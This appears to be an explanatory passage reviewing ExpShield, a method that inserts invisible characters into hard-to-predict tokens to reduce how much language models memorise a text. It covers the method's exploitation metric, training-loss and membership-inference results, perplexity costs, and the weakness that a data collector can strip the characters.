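In *ExpShield*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed a way to make it harder for models to memorise a text's wording. They observed that a model memorises a text mainly through its hard-to-predict tokens, such as rare names. The text's owner uses a small public model to find those tokens and disrupts them by inserting invisible characters. For example, an invisible character in the middle of "language" makes GPT-2 process it as four unusual fragments instead of one familiar word.

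To measure memorisation, the group ranks a text among many others by how well the model predicts it. If $r(x)$ is the rank of text $x$ after training with it and $r_0(x)$ its rank after training without it, the instance exploitation is

$$\text{Ex}(x)=\ln\frac{r_0(x)}{r(x)}$$

Suppose a model that has never seen a short story ranks it 2,000th out of 10,000 texts. If training on the story moves it up to 20th, the exploitation is $\ln 100$, or 4.6. If training on the protected version moves it only to 1,500th, the exploitation is 0.3. Zero means that including the story in training made no difference to its rank, so the measure has a clean-only control built in. A text also doesn't score higher just because it was easy to predict before training.

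The tester has to measure this on the original wording, because the training loss can be misleading. When 80% of the texts in one test carried the strongest version of ExpShield, GPT-2's training loss fell to 2.35, below the 3.56 it reached on unprotected texts. The model had learned to predict the inserted characters. But its loss on the original wording of the protected texts was 4.02, close to the 4.22 before training.

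Liu and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a text was in the training data. An attack scores 1 if it always ranks training texts above unseen ones, and random guessing scores 0.5. On medical dialogues, ExpShield lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.55 for a GPT-2 set up to memorise as much as possible. For the larger Llama2-7B, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.63, so some trace of the texts remained.

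ExpShield slightly worsens the model, although it isn't meant to. The effect was measured by perplexity on new text, which is lower when the model predicts better. Protecting 10% of the texts raised perplexity by 0.79 over unprotected training, while leaving those texts out raised it by 0.54. At 80%, the increases were 10.9 and 8.6. The protected texts therefore contributed neither their wording nor anything else the model could use. Protecting a large share of the texts also hurt other owners, because the remaining unprotected texts stood out more and became easier to identify.

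A protection that stops a model from learning a skill may not stop it from memorising the text, and may even make memorisation worse. MMGuard pushes the training loss far below its normal level, so the model has learned the protected answers almost by heart, at least when the noise and the inserted words are present. Neither the MMGuard paper nor *TextCloak* tests whether the model can reproduce the owner's text. An owner who wants to prevent both skill learning and memorisation needs two tests, one that asks the model new questions and one that gives it the beginning of the original text and checks how it continues.

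An obvious weakness of ExpShield is that software can delete its invisible characters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but assume that the company collecting the text doesn't try to get around protections. They argue that a company that notices the characters would find it easier and legally safer to drop the text. But a company that wants the text can filter out the known invisible characters before training and recover the original wording exactly, which no method for cleaning protected pictures can do.
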